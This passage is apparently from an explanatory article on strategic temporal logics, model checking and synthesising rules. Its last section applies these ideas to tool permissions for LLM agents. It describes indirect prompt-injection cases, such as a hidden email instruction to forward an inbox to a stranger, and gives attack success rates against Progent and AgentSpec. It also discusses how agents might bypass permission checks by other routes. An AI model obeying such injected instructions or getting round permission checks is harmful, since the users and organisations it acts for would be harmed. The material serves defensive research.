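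In Capacity ATL, agents see which states occur and what they themselves do, and can use this to rule out some of the capacities other agents might have. A coalition may therefore need memory to reach its goal, unlike in ATL.

Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, in *Strategic Reasoning with Capacity-Constrained Agents and Imperfect Information*, extend the logic to agents that may also be unsure which state they are in. They call the extended logic Capacity ATEL. In their example, a defender can run a web server with either Apache or Nginx. An attacker who has broken in can gain full control through only one of these programs, and the defender does not know which. The defender can switch to Apache and stay with it, which ensures that the attacker never gains full control without revealing which program it can exploit. If the attacker then takes over, the defender knows that this attacker can exploit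 Apache. Ballot, Malvone and colleagues (2024) apply Capacity ATL to the design of honeypots, decoy systems that defenders use to deceive attackers.

Capacity ATEL also has a dynamic version, in which agents need not settle on a capacity at the start. An agent may use any action that fits at least one capacity compatible with what it has done so far. This version can represent an agent that specialises, or one that loses access through its own actions. In an example about an electricity grid, a server that has read unverified data may no longer update a protected log. This norm depends on the past, and the capacities implement it without any update.

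The dynamic version does not suit every kind of ability. In an arm-wrestling example, it lets a player become left- or right-handed after seeing which hand the opponent favours.

### Lawgivers, attackers and faults

| Logic | What changes | Who makes the change | Can agents gain powers? | How far ahead | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATL-D and ATEL-D | available actions | specified in the formula | yes | no limit | only in ATEL-D |
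| Transfer of control | who controls a variable | specified in the formula, as a gift by the current holder | yes, but the giver loses control | one change of variables | no |
| Dictatorial coalition logic | one agent's power to force the next state | specified in the formula | yes, through new actions | one step per operator | no |
| Action models for coalition logic | results of joint actions, copies of states | specified in the formula | yes, but no new actions | one step per operator | no |
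| LAMB | labels, results of joint actions, new states | specified in the formula | yes, but no new actions | no limit | no |
| Obstruction logic | links, for one move | demon, during play | no | no limit | no |
| Deconstruction, construction and update logics | links, permanently | demon, angel or both, during play | yes, if there is an angel | no limit | no |
| Capacity ATL and ATEL | nothing, though agents learn about capacities | nobody | only in the dynamic version | no limit | yes |

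A lawgiver usually announces a rule and wants to know its effects, so the natural choice is a logic in which the formula specifies the change. ATL-D suits a ban on an action wherever some condition holds, LAMB suits a fine, an action model suits a policy with several stages, and the logic of transfer suits delegation. The basic game logics are less suitable for laws that treat agents differently, because they have only one traveller. A designer could not use them to stop r1 from going left while letting r2 do so.

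An attacker does not announce changes in advance and can respond to what others do, so the analyst has to consider every strategy within the attacker's budget. The game logics allow this. If the attacker's skills are unknown, Capacity ATL and ATEL are more suitable.

Faults are harder to classify. A cable that stays broken resembles a permanent removal, and a connection that fails intermittently resembles an obstruction. But faults are not timed to do the most damage, as a demon's obstructions may be. A system that withstands the demon also withstands faults within the same budget, though this test may reject systems that would almost never fail. *Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2024) adds probabilities to obstruction logic, so it can express how likely a failure is. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) adds real time, which matters if a link has to work again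 before a deadline. For agents with unknown capacities, Ballot, Malvone and Leneutre propose ATL-SA, in which the analyst can specify how likely each capacity is, for example from past statistics.

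## Checking an update and finding one

A designer who has already chosen an update only needs to check whether it secures the goal, which for the oxygen tank means evaluating one formula. A designer who has only the goal must first search through possible sets of rules to find an update. Each of the two robots can have *left*, *right* or both in each of the three places, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible availability functions. With ten places instead of three, there are about 3.5 billion.

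### Checking an update in ATL-D

Galimullin and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a finite model and an ATL-D formula and returns all the states where the formula is true. For a formula [u]ψ, it works as follows:

1. For each clause of u, find the states of the present model where the condition is true.
2. From this, list the actions that the update targets for each agent in each state.
3. Change the availability function accordingly.
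4. Evaluate ψ in the new model. The states where ψ is true there are the states where [u]ψ is true in the old model.

The rest is the standard method for ATL, which repeatedly works out from which states a coalition can force the system into a given set of states at the next step. Take the formula for the two updates that keep the tank out of the heat:

[⊤ : *right* → {r2}]⁺ [¬*atBob* : *left* → {r1}]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ *atBob* R ¬*warm*

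The algorithm first gives *right* to r2 everywhere. In the resulting model, ¬*atBob* is true in the salon and on the balcony, so r1 loses *left* in both. To evaluate the last part, the algorithm starts with the places that are not warm, the salon and Bob's room. It then removes any place where the tank is not with Bob and some joint action leads out of this set. Here it removes nothing, because a tank in the salon can only stay or move to Bob's room. So the formula is true in both places. Without the updates, the robots could go left from the salon to the balcony, so only Bob's room would remain.

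Updates add little computation. Each part of the formula needs evaluating in only one model, so the algorithm builds at most one new model for each update in the formula. The new models also have no more states or transitions than the old one, unlike in logics whose updates create states.

The published pseudocode evaluates each condition again for every agent and every state. If conditions contain updates with their own conditions, and so on, these repetitions multiply at each level, and the total number of evaluations is no longer polynomial. Evaluating each condition once and storing the result solves this.

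Model checking for ATL-D is therefore in P. It is also P-complete, which means one can translate every problem in P into it using very little memory. This follows from the same result for ATL, since every ATL formula is also an ATL-D formula.

"Polynomial" refers to the size of the model, which can be very large. ATL-D models list disabled transitions as well as enabled ones, so a model with ten agents and five actions each needs almost ten million entries per state.

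### Why uncertainty makes checking harder

When agents always know the state, the algorithm can choose their actions separately in each state. A uniform strategy must use the same action in all states that look the same to the agent, and an action that works in one of them may fail in another, so the algorithm has to consider entire strategies instead. An agent that has two actions and can distinguish 30 groups of states has 2³⁰ uniform strategies, or about a billion.

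To evaluate ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ in ATEL-D, the algorithm guesses a uniform strategy for each member of A, deletes the transitions that these strategies rule out, and checks φ on the remaining paths. The guess is short and the check takes polynomial time, so deciding whether a successful strategy exists is in NP.

A formula may also require that a coalition has no successful strategy, and guessing one strategy cannot prove this. Model checking for ATEL-D therefore belongs to a larger class, Δ₂ᴾ, which contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers any yes-or-no question in NP in one step. The algorithm works from the innermost strategic claims outwards and uses the oracle a polynomial number of times.

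Updates make the order of work important, because they change both the agents' actions and what the agents can tell apart. Consider the grant that solved the problem of the two sensors:

[¬*atBob* ∧ ¬*warm* : *right* → {r2}, {r1}]⁺ ⟨⟨{r1, r2}⟩⟩X *atBob*

The strategy that works has r1 go right in the salon and left on the balcony. Before the update, r1 cannot tell these places apart, so this strategy is not uniform. An algorithm that chose strategies before applying the update would miss it. If the update revoked an action, the algorithm could choose a strategy that uses the action the agent has lost.

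Galimullin and colleagues therefore sort the parts of the formula so that the algorithm works out the effects of each update before it evaluates anything the update covers. The algorithm keeps one model instead of building new ones, and labels each action and each link in the observation relations with the sequences of updates after which it still exists.

They prove that model checking for ATEL-D is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, as it is for ATEL, so updates do not move the problem into a harder class. This result depends on the agents having no memory. In *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics*, Galimullin and colleagues note that if uncertain agents can remember the whole history, model checking is undecidable even for ATL, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every model and formula.

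### Finding a law for simple goals

Van der Hoek and colleagues studied the search for social laws in 2007. Their feasibility problem is to decide whether some behavioural constraint makes a given goal hold in every state the system can reach. They prove that this is NP-complete if the goal can be any ATL formula. It can be solved in polynomial time if the goal is propositional, meaning that it combines labels using "not", "and" and "or" but has no strategic operators.

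For a propositional goal φ, a suitable constraint exists if and only if ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩G φ is true in the initial state, where Ag is the set of all agents. If the formula is true, the agents have a joint strategy that keeps φ true forever. The designer can turn this strategy into a law by forbidding every action the strategy does not use. Each agent then has exactly one action in each state, and the system follows the chosen path. Conversely, if a suitable constraint exists, every path it allows is also a path of the original system, so the agents could have chosen to follow that path.

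This method finds a law quickly, but not necessarily a good one. For the two trains and the goal ¬*crash*, one joint strategy is to idle forever, and the corresponding law bans all movement.

The same idea works for updates if every state has its own label and the update can be as long as necessary. The designer grants every action everywhere, looks for a path that meets the goal, and revokes all other actions. Suppose the tank has to reach Bob without getting warm on the way. Once r2 can go right, the robots can do this in one step by both going right, so the designer can force them to:

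[⊤ : *right* → {r2}]⁺ [⊤ : *left* → {r1, r2}]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ ¬*warm* U *atBob*

This formula is true in the salon. Unlike the earlier pair of updates, it guarantees the delivery, but it leaves the robots no choices.

### Why goals about ability are harder

Turning a strategy into a law fails for goals about ability, because deleting actions changes what agents can do. Suppose a goal requires that the eastbound train *can* enter the tunnel. This may be true while both trains idle by choice, but a law that forces them to idle would make it false.

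Even the test for whether a law exists can give the wrong answer, in either direction:

- **The test succeeds, but no law exists.** Let the goal be that the trains have not crashed but could crash, ¬*crash* ∧ ⟨⟨{east, west}⟩⟩F *crash*. When both trains start away from the tunnel, they can keep this true forever by idling. But no constraint can make it true in every reachable state. If the trains could still crash, the crash would itself be a reachable state.
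- **The test fails, but a law exists.** Let the goal be that the westbound train can enter the tunnel safely at the next step whenever both trains are waiting. If the trains start in this position, the goal is false there, so the test fails. But the constraint β1 makes it true.

The designer therefore has to evaluate the goal in the system each candidate law would produce. Checking one candidate takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP, but there may be very many candidates. Shoham and Tennenholtz had already proved that deciding whether a useful law (in their sense) exists is NP-complete.

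### Finding an update is NP-complete

The corresponding task for ATL-D is the bounded update existence problem. Given a finite model, a state, a formula φ and a number n, one has to decide whether some sequence of grants and revocations, with a total length of at most n, makes φ true in that state. The limit n represents how much the designer is willing to change. It also keeps candidates short enough to check, since the condition of an update, unlike a list of states, can be arbitrarily long. (Galimullin and colleagues measure the running time relative to n itself, not the number of digits in n.)

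They prove that this problem is NP-complete, even if only grants or only revocations are allowed. It is in NP because the model-checking algorithm can test any candidate. To show that it is as hard as any other problem in NP, they translate 3SAT into it. In their example, 3SAT has two rules for four switches:

(p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ p₃) ∧ (¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₃ ∨ p₄)

Rule 1 holds if switch 1, 2 or 3 is on. Rule 2 holds if switch 1 or 3 is off, or switch 4 is on. The translation produces a model with a single agent and 14 states:

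| States | Labels | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules | *rule* | go to the next rule (or stay, in rule 2), or to one of the rule's three options |
| Six options, such as "switch 1 is off" | *on* or *off* | go to the switch that the option concerns |
| Four switches | p₁, p₂, p₃ or p₄ | wait |
| Two end states | *on* or *off* | stay |

In a switch state, action α would lead to the *on* end state and action β to the *off* end state, but the agent has neither. An update sets the switches by granting these actions:

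| Actions granted at a switch | Position of the switch | Options that count as satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | not set | neither |
| α | on | "on" |
| β | off | "off" |
| α and β | ambiguous | neither |

The goal formula has to express that every rule has at least one satisfied option:

⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩G (*rule* ∧ ⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩X (¬*rule* ∧ φ_on ∧ φ_off))

Here φ_on stands for

*on* → (⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩X (¬*on* ∧ ⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩X *on*) ∧ ¬⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩X ⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩X *off*)

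and φ_off is the same with *on* and *off* swapped. The goal means that the agent can go through all the rules and that, at each one, it could turn aside to a suitable option. From an "on" option, the agent must be able to reach the *on* end state through the switch, and must not be able to reach the *off* end state. The reverse holds for an "off" option.

Before any update the goal is false, because the agent cannot leave the switch states. One update that makes it true is

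[p₂ : α → {a}, p₄ : α → {a}]⁺

This turns on switches 2 and 4. Switch 2 satisfies rule 1 and switch 4 satisfies rule 2, so the other two can be on or off. If the update instead turned on only switch 1, rule 1 would hold but rule 2 would not. Both rules use the same state for switch 1, so an update cannot turn it on for one rule and off for the other.

The published construction needs a small repair. In a rule state, some actions that the agent lacks would leave it where it is. An update could grant one of these and let the agent stay at rule 1 forever, so the goal could be true even if no setting of the switches satisfied both rules. If these actions lead to the next rule instead, the agent cannot skip any rules and the proof works. For revocations, the agent starts with all the actions, and the update removes those that would put a switch in the wrong position.

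With this repair, the rules have a solution exactly when a suitable update exists, and one can read the solution off the update. A polynomial-time method for finding updates would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

### What NP-completeness means for a designer

NP-completeness does not prove that finding an update takes exponential time, because the P versus NP question is still open. Lance Fortnow, who believes that P and NP differ, writes in the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he expects no proof in his lifetime.

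Until October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis supported a stronger argument. The translation from 3SAT produces a model whose size grows only in proportion to the number of rules and switches, so if 3SAT had needed exponential time, finding updates would have needed it too. This argument fails now that the hypothesis has been refuted.

However, it does not provide a fast way to find updates. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm solves 3SAT and closely related problems, but not NP problems in general. Translating another problem into 3SAT can add so many variables that the gain disappears.

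These results concern the worst case. SAT solvers, which are programs for problems like 3SAT, often work well on the cases people care about, so a designer could translate the search for a short update into a problem for one. The new algorithm is unlikely to help. Fortnow predicts, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that the algorithm will never beat the method that practical solvers use.

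### Finding several laws at once

Galimullin and Kuijer allow a goal to contain placeholders for several unknown laws. The task is to find laws for all of them or to report that none exist. For example, a railway operator may want an everyday law X and an emergency law Y that can be added to it:

[X] (⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬*crash* ∧ ⟨⟨{east, west}⟩⟩F *eastIn*) ∧ [X ∘ Y] ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (¬*eastIn* ∧ ¬*westIn*)

The strategic operators have their ordinary ATL meaning here. Under X, the trains never crash and the eastbound train can still enter the tunnel. Once Y applies as well, no train ever enters the tunnel. If both trains start away from the tunnel, the operator can use β1 as X and a ban on moving while waiting as Y.

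Choosing the laws one after the other might not work. Bench-Capon's rule, under which trains must move unless they have to give way, would be a suitable everyday law by itself. But it leaves each train only one action in every state without a crash, so no later law could restrict the trains further. The operator would have to give up the everyday law to find an emergency law.

Galimullin and Kuijer prove that this more general problem is still NP-complete. Showing that it is in NP is the difficult part, because they set no limit on the length of the laws. In a finite model, a condition matters only for which states it picks out. Fairly short SLAM formulas can separate any two states that the logic distinguishes, so one can replace any working law with another of polynomial size. As before, size counts repeated parts only once.

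In both SLAM and ATL-D, showing that a solution exists means producing the law or update itself. Not every logic that changes models works this way, and Galimullin and colleagues give the example of public announcements in dynamic epistemic logic. There, one can find out whether some announcement would achieve a goal by checking every smaller model that an announcement might produce. But this does not show which formula to announce, and a formula constructed afterwards is usually exponentially long.

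### Software

Researchers have used ATL and ATEL to check electronic voting protocols, smart contracts and an autonomous submarine. Three of the main tools are MCMAS, STV and VITAMIN. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *VITAMIN*, say that MCMAS is one of the most widely used but is hard to extend with new logics and models. They add that STV supports only certain kinds of logic and model, and that both tools require a strong background in formal methods.

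Their own tool, VITAMIN, keeps models, logics and checking methods in separate modules, so that developers can add a logic without changing the rest. A web interface guides less experienced users through entering the agents, states and actions. The 2024 version was a prototype, and Ferrando and Malvone published no performance tests with it. VITAMIN now has several logic modules, including ones for obstruction logic and Capacity ATL. *Don’t Trust Your Agents, Verify Them* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2026) presents a tutorial on the tool for researchers and practitioners.

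Galimullin and colleagues provide pseudocode for ATL-D and ATEL-D, but no implementation. For ATL-D, a developer would mainly have to extend an existing ATL checker with a routine that edits the availability function. Until someone does this, an analyst can edit the model by hand and run an existing checker on the result.

Large models are a more serious obstacle. The number of states multiplies with each new component, so ten trains with three positions each have 59,049 joint positions. To reduce this problem, software can merge states that do not differ in relevant ways, or store sets of states as compact graphs called binary decision diagrams instead of listing each state. Galimullin and colleagues propose using these diagrams for updates too, since an existing checker for dynamic epistemic logic already does so.

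An ordinary model checker can usually report only that a requirement fails. The designer then has to find out why and repair the model. Galimullin and colleagues call for tools that find an update to repair it, preferably one short enough for a person to understand. They suggest building on programs such as BoSy, Strix and ltlsynt, which construct a system from requirements in temporal logic.

They also want formulas that refer to all possible updates, so that a designer can verify that no available update would make a system unsafe. For ATL-D updates of limited length, this is the complement of the update existence problem and therefore co-NP-complete. Without a limit, such formulas may create unexpected computational difficulties. Even simple logics of public announcements become undecidable when formulas can refer to all announcements, although dynamic epistemic logic with the more complex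 action models stays decidable when formulas can refer to all action models.

### Open problems

Galimullin and colleagues name three technical questions that they have not settled.

A formula is satisfiable if it is true in some state of some model. An algorithm that decides satisfiability would let a designer check whether a set of requirements is consistent before building a system. It is not known how hard this problem is for ATL-D and ATEL-D.

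**Axioms.** Neither logic has a complete set of axioms, from which one could derive every formula true in all models. A common method in dynamic epistemic logic is to find axioms for rewriting each formula with updates as an equivalent one without them. This cannot work for ATL-D, because some formulas with grants or revocations have no equivalent without them.

**Finding updates in ATEL-D.** In ATEL-D, an update can achieve a goal by informing agents as well as by changing their actions. The definitions give a lower and an upper bound on the complexity of the bounded problem. If the designer allows no changes, only model checking remains, so the problem is at least as hard as any in Δ₂ᴾ. It is also in Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time with an NP oracle, because one can guess an update and check it this way. Its exact position between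 these two classes is still open.

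## Specifying permitted actions for interacting AI agents

A language model only produces text, so an AI agent built on one acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out. Each call specifies a tool and its arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email. When several agents share accounts or files, the calls one agent is permitted to make affect what the others can achieve. ATL-D describes this kind of situation.

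No published work applies ATL-D to language-model agents. Galimullin and colleagues use robots as their examples. But the main ideas carry over fairly directly:

| Tool permissions | ATL-D |
|---|---|
| Tool call | action |
| The agent's current permissions include the call | has(a, α) |
| Condition in a permission rule | condition of an update |
| Withdrawing access | revocation |
| Giving access | grant |

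Modelling a rule as a revocation works if the rule is regimented, meaning that separate software checks every call and blocks those the rule excludes. A sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never approve a payment that you prepared", does not block anything. The agent may disobey it by mistake or because an attacker has tricked it, so the instruction is closer to a norm that can be broken. An analyst who modelled it as a revocation would prove within the model that the agent cannot approve such a payment, when in fact it can.

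The model also needs an explicit action for doing nothing, since a revocation of all an agent's tools would otherwise fail.

### Two agents and a payment

In a hypothetical example, two AI agents, P and Q, pay a company's suppliers. In every state, each agent can *prepare* a payment, *approve* one or *wait*.

| State | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Start (nothing prepared) | If P prepares a payment, the next state is *byP*, whatever Q does. If only Q prepares one, it is *byQ*. Otherwise nothing changes. |
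| *byP* (P prepared the payment) | If at least one agent approves, the next state is *paid*. Otherwise nothing changes. |
| *byQ* (Q prepared the payment) | The same as in *byP*. |
| *paid* | Nothing changes. |

If both agents prepare a payment at the same moment, P's goes ahead. If the two payments cancelled each other out instead, either agent could block the other forever by always preparing a payment at the same time.

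The company wants every payment to involve both agents, so it revokes *approve* from whichever agent prepared the payment:

[*byP* : *approve* → {P}, *byQ* : *approve* → {Q}]⁻

One can work out the effect from the transitions:

| Claim, evaluated in the start state | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| P alone can force a payment | yes | no |
| Q alone can force a payment | yes | no |
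| P and Q together can make a payment | yes | yes |
| P alone can prevent all payments | no | yes |
| Q alone can prevent all payments | no | yes |

Before the update, Q can prepare a payment and then approve it. If P prepares one at the same time, Q can approve that one instead. After the update, Q can still prepare a payment, but P can leave it unapproved forever. If P prepares one and Q approves it, the payment is sent.

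*The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics*, by Galimullin and colleagues, distinguishes security requirements, which stop unauthorised agents from doing harm, from functionality requirements, which let authorised agents achieve what the system promises. The company can check both with one formula, which is true in the start state:

[*byP* : *approve* → {P}, *byQ* : *approve* → {Q}]⁻ (¬⟨⟨{P}⟩⟩F *paid* ∧ ¬⟨⟨{Q}⟩⟩F *paid* ∧ ⟨⟨{P, Q}⟩⟩F *paid*)

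The last two rows of the table show a side effect. Each agent gains a veto because the other has lost an action, so a single faulty agent can now stop all payments.

The condition has to depend on who prepared the payment. If the company revoked *approve* from P everywhere but not from Q, Q could still prepare and approve payments by itself.

The formula also guarantees less than it may seem to. It means that P cannot force a payment *whatever Q does*, and Q may be an agent that approves everything. The company can model this habit with a second revocation that leaves Q only *approve* when P has prepared a payment:

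[*byP* : *prepare* → {Q}, *byP* : *wait* → {Q}]⁻

If this follows the first update, P alone can force a payment again. The rule therefore protects the company from one hijacked agent only if the other agent checks what it approves. It gives no protection if the same malicious message misleads both agents.

### Permissions that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a check of this kind between an agent and its tools. The system is meant mainly to stop indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in emails or web pages that an agent reads.

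A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the arguments. Rules that forbid take priority over rules that allow, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason, so it can try something else.

The policy can change during a task. A language model writes the first version from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to carry out a to-do list in an email:

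1. At first the agent may only search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a messaging service. The new policy also allows the agent to read emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages.
3. The agent finds out that the right Slack account is called "alice". The policy now allows messages to that account only.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

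In ATL-D terms, the second step is a grant and the third is a revocation. Progent tells them apart with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one did not. If it finds one, the change needs approval from a person or a predefined rule, even if it also removes another permission. Otherwise, the change takes effect automatically. In the tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

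Shi and colleagues regard narrowing a policy as safe because it only removes permissions. The preservation result of van der Hoek and colleagues implies that narrowing cannot make a new harmful state reachable, but narrowing can still shift power between agents. Suppose payments go out automatically unless Q cancels them. Narrowing Q's policy to exclude cancelling would let P force a payment, even though P's permissions have not changed.

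Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of simulated tasks with hidden attacks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB has ten other scenarios.

| Test | Successful attacks without Progent | Successful attacks with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many of their proper tasks as before. These figures are for a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. On AgentDojo, the first policy without later changes reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. Having a person review the first policy and every expansion reduced them to zero.

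ASB also offers some evidence on written instructions. Three older defences only change the wording the model receives, for example by telling it to ignore all commands except the user's task. Shi and colleagues found them ineffective. They tested only models from 2024 and 2025, though, and newer models may follow such instructions more reliably.

One test used a coordinator agent and six specialist agents for areas such as banking and travel. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. However, all seven agents shared one policy because they worked for the same user. Such a policy cannot express the payment rule, because its conditions cover the tool and its arguments but not which agent makes the call.

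Shi and colleagues also describe a set-up with a separate policy for each agent, which would suit the payment rule better. For example, when P prepares payment 17, P's policy could change to forbid P from approving it. The solver would classify this as a narrowing and apply it automatically, but it would compare only P's old and new permissions. P might still be able to get the money out in some other way, depending on what the calls do and what Q may do. An ATL-D model could be used to check this.

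Progent does not cover harmful text that involves no tool call, or attacks that stay within the agent's permissions. Shi and colleagues left two AgentDojo attacks out of their tests because these only steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people easily make mistakes when they write them. It also warns that hidden instructions in a tool's output may lead the update mechanism to loosen the policy. The solver would flag such a change as an expansion, so the danger is that whoever approves expansions will accept it.

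### Rules that do more than block

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language closer to the conditional updates of ATL-D, because its conditions can refer to the situation as well as to the call. Each rule has three main parts: a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule applies before any transfer and requires the user's confirmation if the recipient is outside the family.

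The rules stay the same during a task but, like a conditional revocation, allow different things in different situations. The responses are more varied than a revocation:

| Response in AgentSpec | Closest counterpart in a formal model |
|---|---|
| End the task | a transition redirected to a final state, as in LAMB |
| Carry out a preset action instead | a transition redirected to that action's result |
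| Ask the user | an extra agent, the user, whose consent the action needs |
| Make the model re-examine its plan | a reminder of a norm, after which the agent chooses again |

Unlike a revocation, none of these simply removes one option and leaves the others. To model AgentSpec fully, a designer would need to change transitions as well as the availability function.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three areas. The first was a simulated household robot that received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot carried out between 0% and 79% of these instructions without the rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. The rules also slightly reduced the share of harmless tasks it completed, from 58.62% to 54.26%.

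The second was an agent that writes and runs code. Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. In another 58, the agent had not included the flaw that the instructions asked for. Excluding these, the rules flagged 91%. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless.

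In the third area, a self-driving system obeyed the traffic rules in every scenario once AgentSpec enforced them. Checking the rules took only milliseconds.

Writing rules by hand takes work, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. For the household robot, 95.56% of what these rules flagged was dangerous, but they caught only 70.96% of the dangers. The generated rules also caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. A mistake in a rule is hard to notice unless someone checks what the agent can still do, and a formal model could help with that check.

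### Knowing which agent is acting

The payment rule works only if the payment system can distinguish P from Q. If both agents use the same account, the system cannot identify which one prepared a payment.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a project to adapt existing identity standards to AI agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The project would link each agent's actions to its own identity and to the person it acts for. The proposal is a draft request for comments and reports no measurements.

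Two of its questions directly concern grants and revocations. One is whether permissions can change when an agent's situation does. For example, an agent that gains access to new tools may combine data from several sources into something more sensitive than any of them. In ATL-D, one could apply the new grant and check whether the agent can now reach a state in which it reveals the combined data. This would detect grants that are harmless alone but dangerous together with earlier ones.

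The other question is how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. ATL-D helps less with this, because the designer has to list all the actions in advance.

Booth and colleagues name several standards that could support such changes. SCIM can create, update and revoke agents' identities across systems. NGAC lets events trigger changes in a policy, as the payment rule requires when an agent prepares a payment. In an August 2026 blog post, NIST noted that companies can already issue narrowly limited access credentials that change as needed, but that broad permissions tied to roles remain a problem. The same problem arises in the payment example if the role "payments agent" includes both preparing and approving payments, because either agent can then pay alone.

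*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. The work continues in a series of blog posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The initial project covers only agents inside an organisation, where the owner can control and observe them. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, although a company's purchasing agent may well have to deal with a supplier's agent.

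### What the model leaves out

ATL-D needs a finite list of actions, but a tool that sends email accepts endless combinations of recipients and texts. A modeller has to group them, for instance into emails to colleagues and emails to outsiders. This works only if all emails in a group have the same effect on the goal. But one email to a colleague may be harmless, while another may contain an instruction that takes over the colleague's agent.

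Progent needs no such groups, because its solver reasons about all possible arguments at once. But its policies don't describe what the calls lead to, so it can prove that an agent's permissions have not grown, but not that P is unable to get a payment made. ATL-D can prove that P is unable to do this, though only for a simplified list of calls.

The logic also assumes that each joint action has one known result, but the result of a web search, for example, depends on what is on the web at the time. A modeller can handle this by adding the environment as another agent that picks the result, so that a guarantee has to hold whatever the environment does. The modeller still has to list the possible results, and the model doesn't include their probabilities, so it represents an attack that succeeds 1% of the time the same way as one that succeeds 40% of the time.

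The most serious practical risk is probably that an agent can reach the forbidden outcome in another way. Suppose P can also run a script that sends a payment order straight to the bank. Revoking *approve* then does not stop P from paying alone. A model checker will find this problem if the model includes the script, but if the modeller has forgotten it, the formula will be true in the model even though P can still pay alone in the company.

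The tested systems have the same weakness. AgentSpec stops the household robot from pouring water onto a laptop, but the robot can also drop and throw things, so stopping it from dropping a full mug there would take a separate rule. One AgentSpec rule for the code-writing agent searches the program's text for requests to untrusted websites. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. For goals like these, it is safer to check that the agent can't reach the harmful state (¬⟨⟨{P}⟩⟩F *paid*) than to check that it lacks a particular action (¬has(P, *approve*)).

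AI agents may also change each other's permissions, as when a coordinating agent starts a helper and decides which tools it gets. In ATL-D, the formula specifies every update, so agents can't choose updates themselves. Galimullin and colleagues propose extending the logic so that agents can grant actions to each other or prohibit them. Without that extension, a modeller can record the current permissions in the states and treat "give the helper this tool" as an ordinary action of the coordinator. However, each permission that can be switched on or off doubles the number of states.
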